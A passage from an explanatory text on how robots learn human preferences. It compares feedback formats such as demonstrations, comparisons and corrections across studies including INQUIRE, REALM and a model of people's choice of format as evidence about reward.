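A demonstration has twice the cost of a comparison but needs only 30% more information to be chosen. The rule also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would reduce the 30% to 11%, although the work would be the same. Plain division doesn't have this problem, but neither kind of division determines when the robot should stop asking, whereas the method described earlier, subtracting the cost from the information gain, does.

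The four costs were only an example, and the right ones depend on the task. Koppol and colleagues' participants were quicker with demonstrations than with comparisons in Lunar Lander, one of the tasks Fitzgerald and colleagues used. But Merker and colleagues' participants rated the physical demand of guiding a robot arm by hand about eight times as high as that of comparisons. The assumed ratio of two to one fits neither case well.

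### What INQUIRE chose, and whether it helped

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on simulated teachers in four tasks, with 20 queries per run. When all formats carried the same penalty, it selected one demonstration and then almost entirely comparisons in three of the tasks, though it occasionally returned to demonstrations in Lunar Lander. In the fourth task, which was to estimate eight numbers directly, a demonstration would have revealed the answer, so the researchers excluded that format. INQUIRE selected corrections there for the first 14 to 18 queries and then switched to comparisons.

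With the assumed costs, the method used a wider variety of formats and many more ratings. The ratings came at the start in a simple control task, in the middle in the number task, and at scattered points throughout in Lunar Lander.

Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate weights and better behaviour than any single format. It also did better than a version of DemPref that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same state, which made repeated demonstrations nearly identical. When the researchers counted query costs, INQUIRE also had the best average trade-off between cost and accuracy, though they measured this with the same assumed costs INQUIRE used to choose its queries.

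The comparison with DemPref doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing formats. DemPref selected its comparisons by volume removal, while INQUIRE used information gain, so INQUIRE may have performed better partly because it selected better comparisons. INQUIRE also usually chose one demonstration followed by comparisons, an order that a designer could program in advance. Palan and colleagues had found that one demonstration was the most reliable start. The experiments did not test that fixed order with comparisons chosen by information gain, so they don't show how much INQUIRE gained by choosing formats adaptively.

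The teachers also never made mistakes, and Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes would affect the formats differently. A slightly inefficient demonstration is still mostly right, but a mistaken rating conveys the opposite of what the person meant. They suggest a separate β for each format, which could change which question ranks first. In the earlier example with sixteen behaviours, a comparison was worth more than a demonstration when β was 1. A learner that wrongly assumed β = 20 would ask for the demonstration instead and give it far too much weight.

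### Trying it with real people

For the master's thesis *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023), one of INQUIRE's developers, had 11 people teach programs two tasks, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings to match an assigned pattern. In each session, the program asked ten questions. It chose each question's format from the same four options by information gain, without accounting for effort.

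The programs learned the pizza task well. In Lunar Lander, a program that learned only the weights of the features improved quickly at first but then got worse. It mostly started with corrections and then switched to comparisons, and Callaghan suspects people's answers to the comparisons were hard to learn from. A second program, which also learned an ideal value for each feature, did better but tended to stop improving once it switched to comparisons. Both programs had only 2,200 stored trajectories to work with, which was probably part of the problem, since performance also fell when simulated teachers used the same collection.

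The program chose the formats in every session, so there is no comparison group that used a single format. Callaghan's simulations do include such a comparison. In the pizza task with six features, Callaghan paired three types of simulated teacher with three types of learner. Demonstrations alone matched or beat the learner's own choice of formats in eight of the nine pairings. Some of the differences were small compared with the variation between sessions, but there was no sign of a general advantage from letting the learner choose.

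This result shows that the most informative next question, as the learner calculates it, doesn't always lead to the best behaviour after 20 questions. The learner looks only one question ahead, and some of what it learns about the reward may have little effect on how it should act. The result isn't a strong argument for asking only for demonstrations, because the simulated ones were error-free and took no effort. Callaghan also warns that a system for real users has to consider their effort and frustration.

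Few systems have chosen among formats with real users, even in 2025 and 2026. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) comes close, but its robot asks for help with its current task and doesn't learn a reward function. The robot predicts many ways its movement could continue and estimates how uncertain it would still be after each kind of help. If the predictions form two distinct paths, it asks the person to pick one. If they vary mainly in one direction, it asks for a correction, and if they vary in every direction, it asks the person to take over. It can also carry on without help. As in INQUIRE, help that takes more effort carries a larger penalty, which the researchers adjusted by hand.

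Ten people used this system to help a robot arm pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder and drop it into the right bin. They also used a simpler system that asked them to take over whenever the robot was uncertain. Everyone completed the task with both systems, but the one that chose the kind of help required significantly less time and input. Giving different kinds of help did not significantly increase workload, and seven of the ten people preferred it. The others liked having a single way to help and more control over the robot. People can evidently cope with a robot that switches formats, at least when three lights indicate what to do, but the study doesn't show whether switching would help a robot learn what they want.

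Other recent robots choose what to ask about but keep the format fixed. In the two 2026 studies by Merker and colleagues, for instance, one robot always asked for demonstrations and the other for comparisons.

### When the person picks the format

In everyday use, the person often decides how to respond. Someone standing next to a robot can push it aside, switch it off or leave it alone. Jeon and colleagues point out that this decision, which they call "meta-choice", is also evidence about the reward. If a person switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, they probably thought no correction would be good enough.

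They model the decision as another noisy-rational choice, this time among formats:

P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | Cᵢ]) / Σ exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | Cⱼ])

Here Cᵢ is the choice set for format i, and the expectation is the average reward of the trajectories that would result if the person used that format. The coefficient β₀ measures how reliably people pick the format with the highest average reward. The learner multiplies the probability that the person picks a format by the usual probability of their answer within it.

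Suppose the coffee robot is heading for a crowded part of the table, where any push that keeps it moving towards the user would take the cup over the laptop. Stopping the robot has a reward of zero, while pushing it has a reward of −2 if the user cares mainly about the laptop and 2 if they care mainly about getting their coffee. With β₀ = 1, the first kind of user would choose to stop the robot 88% of the time, and the second 12% of the time. So if the user stops the robot rather than pushing it, the odds that they care mainly about the laptop increase by a factor of about 7.4. A learner that ignored meta-choice would miss this evidence.

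Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who could stop or correct a robot in a grid world with lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so stopping was the better choice. A learner that accounted for the choice of format became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and the same learner became more certain that reaching the goal mattered, since the person could have stopped the robot but didn't. In both cases, it had lower regret in new layouts than a learner that considered only the answer, and its advantage grew with β₀.

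The method can backfire if people choose formats for other reasons. When the simulated people picked a format at random (β₀ = 0) but the learner assumed they had picked carefully, its beliefs were badly wrong and its regret was high. When they picked at least moderately well, the exact β₀ the learner assumed mattered much less. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring meta-choice for people who choose formats poorly.

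Real people may also press the stop button because it is closer than the robot's arm, or avoid corrections because the arm is heavy. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model, so that the learner expects people to use a tiring format only when it is especially worthwhile. They did not test this, and all their experiments on meta-choice used simulated people. If the learner chooses the format, it gets no evidence from the person's choice, but it also can't mistake a choice made for convenience for evidence of a preference.
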